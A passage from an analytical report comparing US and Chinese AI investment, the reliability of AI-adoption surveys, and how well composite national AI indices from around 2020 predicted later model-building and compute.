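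The paper is inconsistent about its $912 billion total, which it describes in one place as the amount the funds "invested" and in another as their capital. It also says that AI firms received 23% of the investment, but their $184 billion is only 20% of $912 billion. The two AI figures would be consistent if $912 billion is the capital and the funds had put about $800 billion of it into firms that the researchers could trace. *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a later summary from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, wrongly says that the AI money went to 1.4 million firms. That is the number of AI firms in the registry, not the number that received investment.

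Adding the $184 billion to China's private total would count some money twice. State funds often invest through private ones, whose deals the databases may already list. Of the 9,623 firms, 4,115 had both state and private investors. State and private investors have also become harder to tell apart. By Wang's account, state-owned investors supplied 82% of the new money going into Chinese venture funds in 2024. Stanford HAI says that its private figures leave out government-backed funding, but Quid describes its data as including stakes held by governments. A round with both kinds of investor, such as DeepSeek's, could therefore appear in full, in part or not at all.

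Announcements of state funds are an even less reliable indicator than the funds' investments. Wang puts the guidance funds' commitments at 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) at the end of 2024, but this is registered capital, which the owners may not have paid in, and it includes infrastructure projects. Without those projects, the figure is 6.4 trillion yuan ($895 billion). Stanford HAI's timeline for March 2025 lists a new state venture fund of $138 billion. Wang describes what appears to be the same fund as 100 billion yuan ($14 billion), with the aim of attracting a trillion yuan ($140 billion) of regional and private money over its lifetime. The larger figure is a target, and most of the money would come from regional and private investors.

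State investment also has different terms. According to Wang, more than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals require the company to buy back the investor's stake, with interest, if it misses a goal such as a stock-market listing by a set date. Founders are often personally liable. This makes the money closer to a loan than most American venture capital is, and a startup that may have to repay it in three years can't use it as freely for long research projects.

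If the Chinese state funds had invested the whole $184 billion from 2015 to mid-2023, they would have averaged about $22 billion a year. The United States has no close equivalent to these funds, but Stanford HAI counts about $20.4 billion in public spending on AI contracts and grants there from 2013 to 2024, or $1.7 billion a year.

### What large companies spend themselves

Startup investment is only part of AI spending, but a Next Web headline about the AI Index described China as "spending 23 times less". Several of the most important companies don't rely on startup investment at all. Google, Alibaba and ByteDance pay for their AI work mainly from their own profits. Our World in Data, which republishes Quid's figures, warns that the figures exclude publicly listed companies, as well as companies' research budgets, capital spending and public funding.

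Capital spending, the money a company puts into long-lived assets such as data centres, is the obvious alternative. Listed companies have to publish it in audited accounts, which makes it more reliable than press reports of funding rounds. Secondary sources can still misreport it. Stanford HAI says Google reported more than $150 billion for 2025, but the accounts of Alphabet, Google's parent, show about $91 billion. Alibaba said in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet's 2025 spending was about five times that yearly average, a far smaller gap than 23 to 1.

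Capital spending is also an imperfect measure of AI investment. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, American companies build many of their data centres abroad, and ByteDance is private and doesn't have to publish accounts. Capital spending also overlaps with startup funding. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $23 billion on computing power in 2025, mostly on rented capacity. The same dollar can therefore be counted both as an investment in OpenAI and as a cloud company's spending on the servers that OpenAI rents. Adding the two measures would overstate the total, more so for the United States, where the largest startups rent the most computing power.

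Chip ownership avoids the double counting, because each chip has one owner. By that measure, the American lead in computing power at the end of 2025 was about 15 to 1, or 9 to 1 with smuggled chips included. The gap in spending is probably smaller, since Chinese buyers often pay more for the same computing power, particularly when they buy smuggled chips.

### How large the American lead is

The published ratio can be corrected step by step, using the figures above. The estimate needs four assumptions:

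- Chinese startups raised $22 billion in 2025, which is four times Zero2IPO's implied first-quarter count.
- State funds put $22 billion into AI that year, the same as their average since 2015.
- The American government spent $1.7 billion on AI contracts and grants, also its earlier average.
- The American share of PitchBook's world total was 83%, as it was of Quid's.

PitchBook's data give a lower estimate of American investment. PitchBook counted $254.4 billion of AI deals worldwide in 2025, according to Crowdfund Insider's *AI Venture Funding Reaches New Highs in Q1 2026, Report Reveals*, compared with Quid's $344.7 billion. Quid's broader definition, which includes debt, may explain much of the difference. If the American share of PitchBook's total was 83%, American investment was about $211 billion.

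| What counts | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index figures as published | $286 billion | $12 billion | 23 to 1 |
| Zero2IPO's count for China | $286 billion | $22 billion | 13 to 1 |
| The same plus government money, with half of China's already in the count | $288 billion | $33 billion | 9 to 1 |
| The same with none of China's already in the count | $288 billion | $44 billion | 7 to 1 |
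| The same with PitchBook's lower American total | $213 billion | $44 billion | 5 to 1 |

The 9 to 1 ratio is the most reasonable central estimate, because state and private money certainly overlap, though nobody has measured by how much. The state figure is the weakest part of the calculation. Beraja and colleagues found that the funds' AI investment had grown steadily since 2015, so the average may understate their investment in 2025. If the funds invested twice the average that year, and none of it overlapped with private money, the ratio would be a little over 4 to 1 using Quid's American total.

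Engineers' salaries and buildings also cost less in China, though advanced chips do not. If half of the Chinese money in the central estimate paid for things that cost half as much as in the United States, the full amount would buy as much as $50 billion does in the United States, and the American lead would shrink from 9 to 1 to about 6 to 1.

The gap remained wide in the first quarter of 2026. The three largest American rounds totaled $172.6 billion by KPMG's count, almost 11 times the $16.2 billion that the Chinese database Zero2IPO recorded for all Chinese AI startups. The ratio is still about 10 with CB Insights' smaller figure for xAI.

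## Surveys of how widely AI is used

AI use is harder to count than chips or funding rounds, so analysts mostly survey firms and workers. In 2025, survey estimates of the American rate of AI use ranged from 10% to 90%. Most of this range comes from differences in who answered, how the researchers weighted the answers and what they asked. Official surveys can support comparisons between European countries, but none of the widely quoted figures allows a reliable comparison of the United States with China.

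### One country, many rates

Stanford HAI's AI Index reports that 88% of organisations used AI in 2025, and 90% in North America. Both figures come from the consultancy McKinsey, which surveys people about their employers. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports 89% for the next round. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries online and weighted their answers by each country's share of world GDP. Some 36% of respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, a size that very few companies reach, so the 89% is a share of respondents, not of companies. Even a multinational counts as using AI if it regularly does so in one business function.

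The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey has a sample of about 1.2 million businesses and covers almost every employer outside farming (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 2026). It asks whether a business used AI in the previous two weeks. The rate was 19.8% in the period ending 3 May 2026 (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). The typical firm in the survey is very small, because 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees and 95% have fewer than 50 (Allen, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, 2026).

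Allen compares the Census rate with rates from two other surveys. The Real-Time Population Survey asks individuals about generative AI, and the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty asks executives about their firms. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) adds a rate from the payments company Ramp, which counts how many of its business customers paid for an AI product in a given month. Ramp's method misses free tools, and a payment doesn't show that anyone used the product.

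| Source of the American rate | Whose use it describes | What counts as use | Date | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, old question | Firms | AI in producing goods or services, past two weeks | September 2025 | 10% |
| Census Bureau, new question | Firms | AI in any business function, past two weeks | November 2025 | 17.3% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers | Generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% |
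| Ramp | Ramp's business customers | Paying for an AI product that month | September 2026 | 55.9% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Firms, weighted by employment | The firm has adopted AI | November 2025 | 78% |
| McKinsey, North America | Respondents' employers | Regular use in at least one business function | 2025 | 90% |

### The Census Bureau's new question

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". A firm that used it only for marketing or bookkeeping should have answered no. The bureau says it framed the question around production rather than simple tasks such as drafting emails. On 17 November, it began asking about AI in any business function.

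Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, reports that AI use under the old wording rose from 4.6% of firms at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. Under the new wording, it was 17.3% in November. Growth in actual use can explain little of that jump. Allen finds that the old series gained 3.9 points in the year to September, so two more months at that pace would have added less than one point. The new wording therefore accounts for roughly 6.5 of the 7.3 points.

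The change affected some industries far more than others. Allen reports that the rate rose by 7.5 points, or 159%, in manufacturing and by 10.6 points, or 47%, in professional services. Those figures imply that the rate in professional services went from nearly five times the manufacturing rate to under three times. A similar change would therefore affect the national rate differently in a country with many factories than in one with many law firms and consultancies. Comparing two countries' rates is safe only if their surveys ask about the same kind of use.

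A Census economist opposed the new wording because it meant starting the series again, according to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. Ramp, which publishes a rival measure of adoption, supports the new wording because it thinks back-office use matters too. The new question is closer to what most readers mean by "using AI", but a single line through the data from 2023 to 2026 will show a boom in late 2025 that is mostly a result of the change in wording.

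The bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months. Goldschlag found that firms correctly anticipated the faster growth of early 2025. In November 2025 they expected the rate to rise by about four points, to about 21% in May. The actual rate was 19.8%, so a little over half of the expected increase had occurred.

### Counting firms or counting employees

The Census Bureau's headline rate gives a shop with three staff the same weight as a chain with 30,000. An employment-weighted rate counts each firm in proportion to its workforce:

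employment-weighted rate = sum, over all firm sizes, of (share of employees × share of firms using AI)

The effect can be calculated from Allen's breakdown of American firms and the Census Bureau's rates for May 2026. The bureau gives no single rate for firms with fewer than 100 employees, so the table uses the rate that produces a national average of 19.8%.

| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Firms using AI |
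|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 97.6% | 34.2% | 19.5% |
| 100 to 249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 32% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 37% |
| **All, weighted by firm** | | | **19.8%** |
| **All, weighted by employment** | | | **About 31%** |

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* uses the survey's individual responses from November 2025 to January 2026 and finds that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. The second rate is about 1.8 times the first. In a 2018 government survey, the ratio was more than 3 to 1, with fewer than 6% of American firms using AI but 18% when weighted by employment, according to Brookings' *How are Americans using AI*. The two surveys asked different questions, so the lower ratio is only weak evidence that small firms have been catching up. What counted as AI had also changed. Manufacturing was among the leading sectors in 2018 but well behind professional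 services by 2025.

Weighting explains less of the disagreement between American surveys than Allen supposed. He attributes most of it to the different mix of firm sizes. The Census rate is 18%, while the executives' survey, which weights by employment, has a rate of 78%. Weighting the Census answers the same way closes 14 of the 60 points between them and leaves 46 unexplained.

Census respondents who don't know whether their firms use AI can't fully explain that gap either. About 10% to 11% of respondents answered "do not know" in late 2025, and if all their firms used AI, the firm-weighted rate would still be only 29%. Allen suggests that the gap may arise because executives feel pressure to report using AI and Census respondents assume the question refers to substantial use. The Census survey also had a response rate of only about 10%, so its accuracy depends on whether the firms that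 replied resemble those that didn't.

Another comparison suggests that the Census survey misses some use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports from that survey's data that firms where at least some workers use AI for their jobs account for 41% of employment. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers use generative AI at work. Both figures can be right only if nearly everyone in those firms uses AI, which is implausible. The Real-Time Population Survey also includes government employees and the self-employed, whom the Census survey leaves out, but they would need extremely high rates of use to account for the difference. The person who fills in the Census form probably doesn't know about all of their colleagues' AI use.

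All of these rates also combine light and heavy use. Only 12% of American workers had used generative AI every day in the previous week, under a third of those who used it at all. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI, but that the executives themselves averaged 1.5 hours of use a week.

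### Europe and the United States

Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, coordinates a yearly survey of firms. It covers only those with at least ten employees and self-employed persons. Firms report whether they use particular technologies, such as text mining, speech recognition and language generation, according to a 2024 release republished by EU Reporter. The share using at least one rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to the EU's portal data.europa.eu. Rates vary widely within the bloc, and in Cyprus the share was 9.27% in 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025).

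National statistics offices have begun to publish results for 2026. In Germany, the share of enterprises using AI rose from 26% to 37% in a year, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). In Finland it reached 55%, up 17 percentage points, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). With growth this fast, comparing data a year apart can easily put two countries in the wrong order.

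The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, also compares business use of AI, but it relies largely on national surveys such as these, so the differences between those surveys affect its comparisons too. Its online observatory, OECD.AI, separately measures AI skills using the skills people list on LinkedIn. By that measure, which Haag reproduces, AI skills are 2.6 times as common in the United States as in the world on average, compared with 1.4 times in Britain and 1.3 times in Germany.

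| Survey | Question | Sample | Smallest firm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | AI in any business function, past two weeks | Firms, official sample | One employee | United States 19.8% (May 2026) |
| Eurostat and national offices | Use of listed AI technologies | Firms, official samples | Ten people | EU 20.0% (2025); Germany 37%, Finland 55% (2026) |
| OECD.AI | AI skills on LinkedIn profiles | LinkedIn members | No cut-off | United States 2.6, Germany 1.3 (world = 1) |
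| McKinsey | Regular use in at least one business function | People answering online | No cut-off | Greater China 88%, North America 90%, Europe 91% (2025) |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | Use of AI | Online panel | No cut-off | China 89%, United States 53%, Germany 51% |
| Japan's communications ministry | Use of generative AI | Online panel | No cut-off | China 81.2%, United States 68.8%, Germany 59.2%, Japan 26.7% |

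Germany and Finland can be compared because their statistical offices ask about the same technologies in firms of the same size. The American figure of 19.8% and the European figure of 20.0% are not comparable, despite being close, because they come from different years, questions and kinds of firm. Such comparisons can mislead, as in Haag's table of official statistics from 2025, which lists Germany at 19.8% and the United States at 9.4%. The American figure in that table comes from the Census Bureau's old question.

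Leaving out the smallest American firms would make the samples more alike and probably raise the American rate, but it couldn't put the United States ahead of Germany. The highest rate in any American size group is 37%, for firms with 250 or more employees, which equals the German rate for all firms with ten or more.

In spring 2026, 83% of Finnish firms with at least 100 employees used AI, compared with about 34% of American firms of that size. Finland may be well ahead, but a gap of almost 50 points between large firms in two rich countries suggests that the survey questions differ too. A company that ticks "speech recognition" on a list may not think of its transcription software when asked whether it used AI in the past two weeks.

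Yotzov and colleagues asked executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions and got a different order. The American part is the Atlanta Fed's survey, which found a rate of 78%, compared with 69% across all four countries. If the researchers weighted the countries equally, the other three averaged less than 69%, so the United States was ahead of them as a group. The shared questionnaire makes the countries easier to compare, but executives who agree to take part may be unusually interested in AI. Together, the surveys don't establish whether American or German firms use AI more. Eurostat's series is the best available outcome measure for testing older indicators of diffusion, but only within Europe.

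### Chinese figures and online panels

The most quoted rates of AI use in China, between 81% and 89%, come from surveys by foreign organisations. McKinsey's regional rates for 2025 all lie between 82% and 91%, which is too narrow a range to separate China from anywhere else. Greater China and McKinsey's group of developing markets both scored 88%. Saturated mathematics tests for AI models have the same weakness, because nearly all the scores are close to the top of the scale.

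In the other two surveys, China leads the United States, by 36 points in the Melbourne and KPMG survey and by 12 in the Japanese one. Both used online panels, pools of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires. In a country where nearly every adult is online, a panel can represent the population fairly well. But in China and India, panel members tend to be more urban, better educated and better off than average, and such people are also more likely to use AI. Pollsters usually weight responses by age, sex and region, but this doesn't help if the panel has hardly any farm workers or older villagers.

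The bias could be large enough to reverse the order of China and the United States. Suppose the Japanese ministry's 81.2% is right for the kind of people the panel reaches, that they make up 60% of Chinese adults, and that 30% of other Chinese adults use generative AI. The national rate would be about 61%, below the American 68.8%. The 60% and 30% are invented, and the survey doesn't measure the real values.

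Rankings of countries with good internet access can also differ between sources. Italy has the highest rate of any G7 country in the Melbourne and KPMG survey, at 60%, but the lowest of the six G7 countries with official figures in Haag's table, at 8.3%.

### Usage records from AI companies

Companies that sell AI can count use directly, but only of products they can observe. Microsoft publishes estimates of the share of each country's population that uses AI. It builds them mainly from activity on its own software, which it scales up to allow for other devices and for people without internet access, although Stanford HAI calls the estimates survey-based. For the second half of 2025, the United Arab Emirates came first with 64.0%, Singapore second with 60.9%, and the United States 24th with 28.3%.

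The American figure conflicts with a survey in the same chapter of the AI Index, which found that 56% of American adults used generative AI by early 2026. If the survey is right and both sources count the same kind of use, Microsoft's method detects about half of American users. It must detect a larger share in Singapore, because otherwise the true rate there would be 120%. This difference may partly explain why the United States ranks 24th.

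China isn't in Microsoft's top 30, so its rate must be below the 26.5% of Costa Rica, which ranks 30th. That is less than a third of the 89% in the Melbourne and KPMG survey. Microsoft's estimate is probably too low, since many Chinese people use AI through phone apps such as ByteDance's Doubao, and Microsoft's systems record little of that use. The survey panel's figure is probably too high. A range from under 26.5% to 89% is too wide to rank China against any large economy.

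Anthropic measures the use of its model Claude. Its index compares two shares:

usage index = country's share of all Claude use ÷ its share of the world's working-age population

Anthropic's index of Claude use compares each country's share of use with its share of the world's working-age people, so a country with 2% of the use and 1% of the people scores 2. The score depends on Claude's popularity as well as on how much AI the country uses, so a country that relies on ChatGPT or DeepSeek will score low however much AI it uses. The index excludes China, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Close to 40% of Claude use is for computing and mathematical tasks, so countries with many programmers also tend to score higher. The index is better evidence of what people use AI for than of how many people use it.

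A country's score can also fall while its use grows. If Claude use doubles worldwide and rises by half in one country, that country's score drops by a quarter.

### Ratios that can rise for two reasons

Bertamini and colleagues examined this problem in an index that OECD.AI publishes with LinkedIn data. The index tracks how fast the hiring of people with AI skills grows compared with all hiring:

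hiring index ≈ growth in AI hiring − growth in all hiring

LinkedIn has many more members in some countries than in others, and subtracting one growth rate from the other removes much of the effect of that difference. But the observatory doesn't publish the two rates, so readers can't distinguish between very different events that produce the same number.

| AI hiring | All hiring | Index |
|---|---|---|
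| Up 10% | No change | +10 |
| No change | Down 10% | +10 |
| Down 5% | Down 15% | +10 |

Across 27 European countries, the median index rose from −4.3 in 2023 to 6.8 in 2024 and 8.0 in 2025. Employers may have been hiring more AI specialists, or fewer other workers. An adoption rate can likewise rise without any firm adopting AI. If 180 of 1,000 firms use AI and 100 of the others close, the rate rises from 18% to 20%.

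The researchers also showed algebraically that the index alone cannot establish whether AI is costing jobs. Any link between the index and employment mixes AI's effect on jobs with any difference in how strongly AI hiring and other hiring follow the business cycle, and with shocks that affect both AI hiring and employment. Without the separate counts, any observed link is consistent with any true effect, including none. Publishing total hiring would remove the business-cycle part but not the shared shocks. If the two errors partly cancelled, removing one could leave the estimate further from the truth.

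In data for 24 countries from 2019 to 2024, a one-standard-deviation rise in the index was associated with employment growth about 0.5 points lower. The smallest effect the data could reliably detect was 1.8 to 4.5 times that size. In newer data running to 2025, the link disappeared when the researchers excluded 2021, the year a redesign of the European labour survey caused a break in the series.

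The index also changed between releases without published notice. The researchers had an older copy and a refreshed one, which overlapped for 208 combinations of country and year. In at least 81 of these, the two copies disagreed on whether AI hiring was outpacing other hiring. Anyone comparing countries with this index therefore needs to record which version they used, because a later version could reverse the result.

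### Adoption and national power

A high adoption rate shows that a country's people and firms can get AI and find it useful, but not who built the models. The Census Bureau counts American companies that run Chinese open-weight models as AI users like any others. In Microsoft's estimates of adoption, Norway and Ireland rank third and fourth without having built a frontier model, while the United States, which has the best models, ranks 24th.

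Some scholars think that adoption matters more than invention in the long run. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, change the balance of power as they spread across the whole economy over decades, and that being first to invent them matters less. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the strongest economy. Ding attributes this to the United States spreading new methods of machine production through more industries and training more ordinary engineers to use them. Ding has also argued that forecasts of Chinese dominance give too much weight to research and too little to China's weaker record of spreading technology.

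History supports the claim that diffusion is slow. Goldschlag cites estimates that electricity supplied 9% of the power in American factories in 1909 and 53% in 1929. The claim about China is more doubtful when applied to factories. China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Many robots contain little AI, but this share shows that China doesn't have a general problem with adopting machinery.

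The main reply to Ding is that AI may not behave like electricity, since AI models could help design better ones, which generators couldn't do. A country with the best models could use them to speed up its AI research or break into other countries' computer systems, gaining a large advantage before anyone's factories had reorganised. Another worry is that firms that rely on foreign AI services can lose access if the supplier or its government cuts them off. Downloaded open-weight models reduce this risk, though the firms still need chips to run them.

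The two sides disagree mostly about speed. Ding's argument holds if the best Chinese models stay three to eight months behind and companies take years to reorganise around AI, because a lead that short would matter little to the economy. It fails if the leader's models help build better successors, so that a short lead grows. Evidence of this would have to come from AI laboratories, because surveys of firms don't measure it.

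The surveys are also weak evidence for Ding's argument, which depends on firms changing how they work, because most surveys record only whether firms use AI at all. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 37% of respondents credited AI with any effect on their organisation's operating profit in 2026, about the same as a year earlier. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), from Britain's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, is more detailed and covers the share of staff who use AI, how often they use it and what the firm spends on it. If several countries asked those questions in the same words, the answers would be better evidence of diffusion than any adoption rate in use today.

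## Country rankings from around 2020 and what happened next

Public AI rankings from around 2020 correctly put the United States and China ahead of every other country, but a ranking by gross domestic product (GDP) would have done the same. Below the top two, the AI rankings were barely better than chance at picking the countries that went on to build notable models. None implied an American lead in AI compute as large as the one that followed. Some of these rankings use a single indicator, such as supercomputer performance or private investment, and others are composite indices.

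### How a composite index works

The people who build a composite index choose the indicators, scale them so that dollars and papers fit on the same range, give each one a weight, and add up the results. Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool is a useful example because its makers publish every weight. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, describe 42 indicators for 36 countries, grouped into eight themes such as research, economy and infrastructure. They scale each indicator from 0 to 100:

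scaled score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

A theme's score is the weighted average of its indicators, and a country's overall score is the weighted average of its themes.

The weights alone can decide which country comes out ahead. In the invented example below, the scaled scores are in brackets.

| Country | AI papers | Private investment | Firms using AI |
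|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 (100) | $12 billion (50) | 20% (100) |
| B | 60,000 (50) | $22 billion (100) | 20% (100) |
| C | 20,000 (0) | $2 billion (0) | 10% (0) |

If papers have a weight of 50%, investment 30% and use 20%, country A scores 85 and country B scores 75. If papers and investment swap weights, A scores 75 and B scores 85, though neither country has changed. No fact about AI makes one set of weights correct.

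Scaling can also reverse the order. Suppose B leads under the second set of weights, and the compilers then add a country D with $102 billion of investment and middling values on the other indicators. A's investment score falls from 50 to 10 and B's from 100 to 20, because D now sets the top of the scale. A then leads B by 55 to 45, although neither A's nor B's data has changed.

In real indices, the United States is an outlier like country D. If the lowest country's investment is near zero, China's private investment would have earned a scaled score of about 42 out of 100 in 2020 and about 4 in 2025, even though the recorded amount rose from $9.9 billion to $12.4 billion. Every other country's score shrinks in the same way. Investment keeps its nominal weight in the index, but it now does little except separate the United States from everyone else.

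Four senior members of Stanford's AI Index team each proposed a set of weights, and the team used the median for each item. An indicator's overall weight is its share within its theme multiplied by the theme's share.

| Indicator | Share of the overall score |
|---|---|
| TOP500 supercomputers (number and combined speed) | 8.8% |
| Having a national AI strategy (yes or no) | 4.4% |
| Internet download speed | 3.7% |
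| Notable models | 3.7% |
| Private AI investment | 3.6% |

A government that publishes a strategy therefore gains more points than any country can gain for notable models. Faults in the index's sources also affect its scores. For example, China scores lower on the largest item in the table because it stopped submitting supercomputers.

The team considered education and responsible AI relatively important but gave each a weight of only 2 out of 10, because the data covered too few countries. When a country has no value for an indicator, the team gives it the median, which helps countries that would have scored below the median and hurts those that would have scored above it.

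Small differences in score affect rank most in the middle of the table. In the ranking for 2023, Canada was 14th with 15.71 points and Italy was 22nd with 14.11, a gap of eight places for 1.6 points. A country with Italy's score and no national strategy would gain 4.4 points by publishing one, enough to reach eighth place, just ahead of Germany. Fattorini and colleagues advise readers to treat ranks outside the top few flexibly. They also let users change the weights, which is more honest than publishing a fixed ranking, though most people will see only the default ranking.

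### Where the indices place China

In October 2025, Haag compared four widely cited indices. China came just behind the United States on one of them and behind most of the G7 on two others.

| Index | Countries covered | United States | United Kingdom | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, AI vibrancy | 36 | 1st | 3rd | 2nd | 4th |
| World Intellectual Property Organization, innovation | 133 | 3rd | 5th | 11th | 39th |
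| Oxford Insights, government AI readiness | 188 | 1st | 5th | 23rd | 46th |
| International Monetary Fund (IMF), AI preparedness | 174 | 3rd | 13th | 30th | 71st |

Italy is the only G7 country below China on the Oxford and IMF indices. Haag labels the Stanford scores as 2025, but they are identical to those Fattorini and colleagues published for 2023, so the table compares different years as well as different methods.

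Much of the disagreement comes from whether an index is based on totals or on averages and institutions. Stanford's default ranking counts all of a country's papers, patents and models, which favours countries with large populations. The IMF and Oxford indices measure how prepared a country is to use AI, so a rich country with good public services can do well without building any AI. Switching Stanford's ranking to amounts per person puts Luxembourg first, Singapore second and the United States third.

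Indices already disagreed about China around 2020. Oxford Insights' 2020 index ranked it 19th, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Index 2020 published* (2020), while another index from the same period ranked it second. The Oxford researchers explained at the time that they measured readiness, not implementation, and that China made better use of its abilities than many countries with higher scores. By 2024 China had slipped to 23rd in the Oxford index, even though its companies had come within months of the best American models. The index is therefore a poor guide to frontier capability, though it may be useful for judging governments.

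### Five rankings and twelve countries

The test covers the G7 (the United States, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Canada), plus China, South Korea, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates.

The TOP500 list gives each country's share of supercomputer performance. In June 2020 the United States had 29%, China 25% and Japan 24%, according to *Highlights of the 55th TOP500 List* (Strohmaier, 2020). Italy and France had 4% each, Germany 3%, and Britain and Canada 1% each.

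The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) recorded $23.6 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2020, $9.9 billion in China and $1.9 billion in the United Kingdom. Israel, Canada, Germany, France, India and Japan followed. The report counted startups that had raised at least $400,000, but Stanford now uses a minimum of $1.5 million, so the 2020 and 2025 figures don't cover quite the same companies.

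Tortoise, a British news company, published the first Global AI Index in December 2019, ranking 54 countries. The United States scored 100 and China 58.3, with Britain, Canada and Germany next, as Zhang reported in the South China Morning Post. In the interview *On the Global AI Index* (2020), Tortoise's Alexandra Mousavizadeh said that all of its sources were publicly available except Crunchbase, which supplied the data on companies. The index therefore had the same gaps as startup databases.

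The lower places in Tortoise's index changed quickly, with three countries ranking fifth within a few editions. Germany was fifth in the first edition, and Israel took fifth place from South Korea in a later one, according to VentureBeat's *AI investments see largest year-over-year growth in 20 years*.

Stanford's vibrancy ranking wasn't available in 2020, so it belongs in the test only as a rough extra. According to what appears to be an early description of the tool, copied on Roger Swannell's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, its makers avoided a single ranking because one could be "highly subjective or skewed". Fattorini and colleagues later calculated rankings back to 2017, which put China first in 2017 and the United States first from 2018. Britain and India formed a fairly stable group below them, while France, Germany, Japan, Singapore and South Korea kept changing places further down.

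The fifth ranking is by 2020 GDP at market exchange rates, which contains no information about AI. Its top five are the United States, China, Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, with India and France close behind.

### Scoring the rankings

One outcome is the number of notable models each country produced. Based on the AI Index editions of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the United States produced 151 from 2023 to 2025, China 60 and France 12. South Korea and Canada produced 6 each, Germany, Israel and the United Kingdom 5 each, and the United Arab Emirates 3. Japan, India and Italy do not appear in any of the published charts.

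For 2025 alone, Stanford HAI puts South Korea third, with 5 models, and lists one each from Britain, Canada, France and Hong Kong. Those four tie for fourth, so there is no strict top five. The last column of the table therefore compares each ranking's top five with the six countries in the test that had any notable model in 2025.

| Ranking | Its top five among the twelve | Matches with the top five for 2023–25 | Matches with the six that had a model in 2025 |
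|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, 2020 | US, China, Japan, Germany, UK | 2 | 3 |
| TOP500 performance, June 2020 | US, China, Japan, Italy, France | 3 | 3 |
| Private AI investment, 2020 | US, China, UK, Israel, Canada | 3 | 4 |
| Tortoise, December 2019 | US, China, UK, Canada, Germany | 3 | 4 |
| Stanford, calculated later for 2020 | US, China, probably UK and India, one other | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 |

The AI indicators beat GDP by one country at most. Even that is less impressive than it looks, because every ranking in the table gets two matches from the United States and China. Picking those two and three other countries at random would have scored 2.9 on average in the first column and 3.2 in the second, while the best AI rankings scored 3 and 4.

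Other indicators from the time did no better. Oxford Insights' top five for 2020 were the United States, the United Kingdom, Finland, Germany and Sweden, which gives one match in the first column and two in the second. The AI Index also used LinkedIn data to rank countries by growth in AI hiring since 2016. Brazil, India, Canada, Singapore and South Africa led, and China came last of the 14 countries. Hiring can grow quickly in a country that starts with few AI specialists, so its growth shows little about which countries have the most specialists. LinkedIn also covered less than 40% of China's workforce.

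Stanford's ranking for 2023, a more recent and more elaborate index, did no better. Its top five were the United States, China, the United Kingdom, India and the United Arab Emirates. That gives two matches and three, the same as GDP with data from three years earlier, even though the index had the unfair advantage of including the number of notable models in 2023. The index aims to measure activity of all kinds, so this doesn't prove that it fails at its purpose, but it is a reason not to read it as a forecast of which countries will build good models.

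AI compute is the other outcome, and the public data are complete enough to rank only the United States and China reliably. Haag gives the United States 74% of the performance of known AI clusters, China 14% and the European Union 4.8%. The remaining 7% covers Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea, India, Israel, the Emirates and the rest of the world. Pilz and colleagues, who compiled an earlier version of the same data, describe Britain, Germany and Japan as marginal. All the rankings in the table, including GDP, put the United States and China in the top two places.

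Malaysia isn't among the twelve countries, but it could well rank third by the computing capacity located there. The DayOne campus in Johor has an estimated 584,000 H100-equivalents. Pilz and colleagues found 50,000 in the whole European Union in March 2025, or 250,000 to 500,000 after allowing for what they missed. The estimates are more than a year apart in a period of fast growth, but they show how far the location of data centres can differ from rankings based on research or startups.

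*Who Is Winning the AI Race*, published in 2021 by the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, compared only three places, so the top-five test doesn't apply to it. It treated the United Kingdom as part of the European Union. After adjusting for size, it gave the United States 58.0 points, the European Union 24.2 and China 17.8. Without the adjustment, China came second.

We can check the adjusted order by dividing outcomes by the number of workers (about 170 million in the United States, 220 million in the EU and 770 million in China). By Pilz and colleagues' figures, the United States had about 5,000 H100-equivalents per million workers in March 2025, the EU 230 and China 140, which matches the scorecard's order. The order was wrong for models, since China produced 30 notable models in 2025 and Europe, including Britain, produced two.

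### Japan and its one machine

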